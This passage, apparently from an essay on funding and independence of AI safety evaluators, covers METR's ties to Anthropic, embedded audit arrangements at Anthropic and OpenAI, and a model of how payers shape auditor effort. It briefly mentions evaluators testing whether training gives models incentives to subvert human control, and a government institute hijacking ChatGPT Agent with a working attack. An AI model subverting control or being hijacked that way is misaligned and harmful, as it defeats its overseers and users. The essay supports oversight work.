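Former colleagues and friends can also influence an evaluator. METR grew out of a research centre led by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and some of its staff came from Anthropic. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed METR as an outside evaluator in September 2026, David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, questioned whether it was fully independent. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that he pointed to its links with staff and investors connected to Anthropic. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion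 piece, adds that Christiano once shared a house with Amodei and objects to METR's links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into research on AI risk.

These ties could bias METR in opposite directions. Friendship with people at Anthropic might make it lenient towards Anthropic's models, while a shared belief that AI is very dangerous might make it raise false alarms about every company's models. Some critics accuse METR and Anthropic of seeking regulation that would hurt competitors and open-source projects. Infobae says there is no evidence that METR follows Anthropic's instructions or that the two have a coordinated strategy.

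METR doesn't seem to have answered Sacks directly. Its published policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. That policy and its ban on donations from developers' employees address most financial conflicts, but not friendships or shared beliefs. Having a second team re-check METR's work would be more informative than tracing who once lived with whom, because it could show whether METR's mistakes tend to favour Anthropic.

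### Anthropic lets METR in

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work inside the company with access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic is encouraging its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without approval, according to CNA. Anthropic can remove only information in a few narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly and describe the kind of information that is missing. Readers of METR's reports on Anthropic can therefore learn that something was left out, which OpenAI's 2025 contracts didn't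 guarantee.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-tier system in which METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, may publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. This rule lets Anthropic withhold findings that might be too dangerous to publish in full, such as those about biological weapons, but also findings that are merely embarrassing.

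Anthropic wants its evaluators to have deep expertise, access that extends to training and safeguards, freedom to publish, and independence. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic defines independence as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture seems to fail that test because Anthropic pays it. METR meets the financial condition but still relies on Anthropic's offices, equipment and goodwill.

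The METR team also works in isolation, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means fewer colleagues can catch the team's mistakes.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. METR may have the money to send more people, but Anthropic would have to admit them. Unlike a bank, Anthropic can presumably end the arrangement.

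### OpenAI's dismissals and pilot audits

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, OpenAI published principles for its assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles give OpenAI time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible for a flaw criminals could exploit, but a long one could leave customers relying on a model with a known fault.

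In October, CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. All three had worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

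Outsiders can't tell who is right, but even justified dismissals could make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If employees stay silent, d falls even if the evaluator is well funded.

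On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilot audits by Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a broader survey. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, which is closer to consulting than to auditing.

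Apollo and Transluce published many of their terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states plainly that its access is not "employee-like".

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models and selected evaluations |
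| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages them to share information | OpenAI selects them, though Apollo can suggest names | OpenAI provides researchers who can give context |
| What the developer can keep out of the report | A few narrow categories | Confidential information | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

OpenAI agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This prevents Apollo from publishing rumours. It also lets OpenAI keep a true finding out of the report by declining to confirm it, if Apollo can't establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined.

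Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, but its complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or refused, so readers can judge how much access it had. It isn't taking payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

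According to thezvi, none of the four audits checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. Von Arx objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Korbak, quoted by Boise State Public Radio, considered Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" and thought OpenAI was quietly retreating from it. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such audits and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

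The disagreement became public in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised. He wrote that OpenAI took the full scope of the evaluation to mean only part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access the company initially planned to give. Chen said evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the transcripts and the monitors, were in contact with staff, and could ask for more. Infobae notes that neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

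Apollo is supposed to assess, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert human control. If it sees only one stage of training, it can find such incentives only in that stage. Nightingale predicts that Apollo will probably have to report an inconclusive result. That would be better than a false clean report, because nobody would take it as reassurance, but faults in the rest of the training would remain undiscovered.

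### The same money from different payers

Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend a way to fund auditors, and nobody appears to have published a study that varies both the budget and the incentives of AI auditors. The model of auditor effort can at least show how much the effect of funding on audit quality depends on who controls the money.

Suppose the commercial auditor with $20 million of other exposure is auditing a system that has a 30% chance of a fault, and also expects future income from whoever pays for its audits. A developer withdraws that income after an unwelcome report, an independent fund withdraws it if the auditor is found to have missed a fault, and a donor who has made an irrevocable grant can't withdraw it.

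| Who controls the future income | Chance that a miss is exposed | Faults found with $4 million | Faults found with $8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 50% | 48% | 34% |
| Developer | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Irrevocable grant | 50% | 57% | 57% |
| Irrevocable grant | 20% | 7% | 7% |
| Independent fund | 50% | 62% | 66% |
| Independent fund | 20% | 21% | 30% |

Doubling the auditor's income lowers detection if the money comes from the developer and raises detection if it comes from the fund. When the chance of exposure is 20%, an auditor paid by the developer does no testing at either income. With $4 million at stake, it would still report a fault it found by chance, but with $8 million at stake, it would hide the fault. An auditor paid by the fund would report any fault it found.

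The table assumes that the auditor wants only profit. An evaluator that spends its whole budget on testing could find more faults with funding from any source in the table, but it might be reluctant to report those faults if the developer provided the money.

Studies of financial auditing have produced conflicting evidence on whether high fees make auditors lenient. AI developers may have more power over their auditors than most companies do, because they can withdraw access as well as fees. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the auditor's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?"

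### A pooled fund or a compulsory levy

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would need a record of testing AI systems and good security of their own. They would have to rotate off a company after a set period, and could report attempts at interference through a protected channel.

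Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so contributions would grow as companies spent more. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that companies with capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion would each contribute $10 million to $50 million, which they note is roughly what large American companies pay for their financial audits.

Koivula and Tlaie's plan resembles the central pool in Gujarat, where reports became much more accurate. But Gujarat also assigned auditors at random and re-checked their work, and the plan includes neither. If the people running the fund never found out which assessors had missed faults, they couldn't withdraw work from the careless ones, so extra money would have the same effect as the irrevocable grant in the table.

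A voluntary fund would also leave companies some power over assessors. If six companies contributed equally, a company that would quit over an unwelcome report would control a sixth of the fund. By the earlier rule, an assessor paid only by the fund would report the fault if the chance of exposure was at least 17%. If one company contributed $50 million and the other five $10 million each, the largest contributor would control half the fund and the threshold would be 50%. All six might also quit together over a finding that threatened the whole industry, such as a fault that every model shared.

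A compulsory levy would remove the threat to quit. Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue projected over a full year, was $47 billion in May 2026, so a levy of 0.1% would have raised

0.001 × $47 billion = $47 million a year

That amount, from a single developer, is nearly six times what METR spent in 2024. A levy based on run rate would fluctuate, because run rate projects revenue from a short period over a full year. Actual annual revenue would be a steadier base.

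Auditors could hardly spend all that money on useful testing at once. On the invented detection curve, all the spending beyond the first $4 million would raise detection by less than two percentage points. The excess would do more good if it funded second teams to re-check audits, training for new evaluators, or research on how to inspect developers' secrets safely.

A levy determines only where the money comes from. If the developer could decide which auditor received its $47 million, it could still choose a lenient one, and a larger levy would make its business more valuable to auditors. A separate body would have to assign the auditors, and it would need protection from developers' lobbying. No AI levy of this kind seems to have been tested.

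### Governments, insurers and donors

A government institute can spend a larger budget on testing without worrying about losing a client. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. CAISI first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. After more work, it combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and built an attack that succeeded about half the time. This is one case, reported by the company whose product was tested, but it illustrates why an auditor needs time to follow up on a finding.

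Public funding can bring political pressure instead of commercial pressure. President Trump praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC, and signalled that he didn't want to impede the industry's growth. An institute under such a government may hesitate to publish a finding that would delay a major release, and a larger budget would give it more to lose. An institute under a government eager to regulate might instead exaggerate the risks it finds.

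Frontier AI has several features that Stein and colleagues associate with heavier government involvement in audits. Their comparison supports such involvement only indirectly, because it didn't measure accuracy.

A government can also license private auditors without paying them. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, includes a version of Fathom's proposal for licensed verifiers, and OpenAI has said it supports that part. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depended on AI labs for revenue might start "rubber-stamping". The risk of losing a license gives a private auditor a reason to be rigorous, but if developers still choose and pay their verifiers, extra fees would work against that incentive.

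Higher premiums from AI developers would lead an insurer to do more testing only if it also raised its coverage limit. Otherwise, it would earn more profit but have no new reason to test. Koivula and Tlaie want insurers to cut premiums for companies that undergo credible assessments. The insurer would have to choose the assessor or approve its methods, because a discount for any clean report would give developers another reason to find a lenient auditor.

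Koivula and Tlaie cite as a precedent the association that German businessmen set up to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865. The members would share the cost of an accident, so they had reason to want accurate inspections. The TÜV organisations grew out of that association, and one of them later certified the company that made the fraudulent breast implants. In that case the manufacturer was the client, and the certifier was not insuring its products.

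Donors have so far paid for much of the independent testing. Their money can directly fund longer runs and better tasks, and METR's published estimates show what such testing can achieve. There is no comparable evidence on whether more donations make evaluators report more candidly. Donors could encourage accuracy by reserving part of each grant for a second team to check the results, and by renewing grants based on how accurate the results prove to be, regardless of how alarming they are. But the second team would need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. An insurer could make access a condition of its cover, and a government could require it by law.
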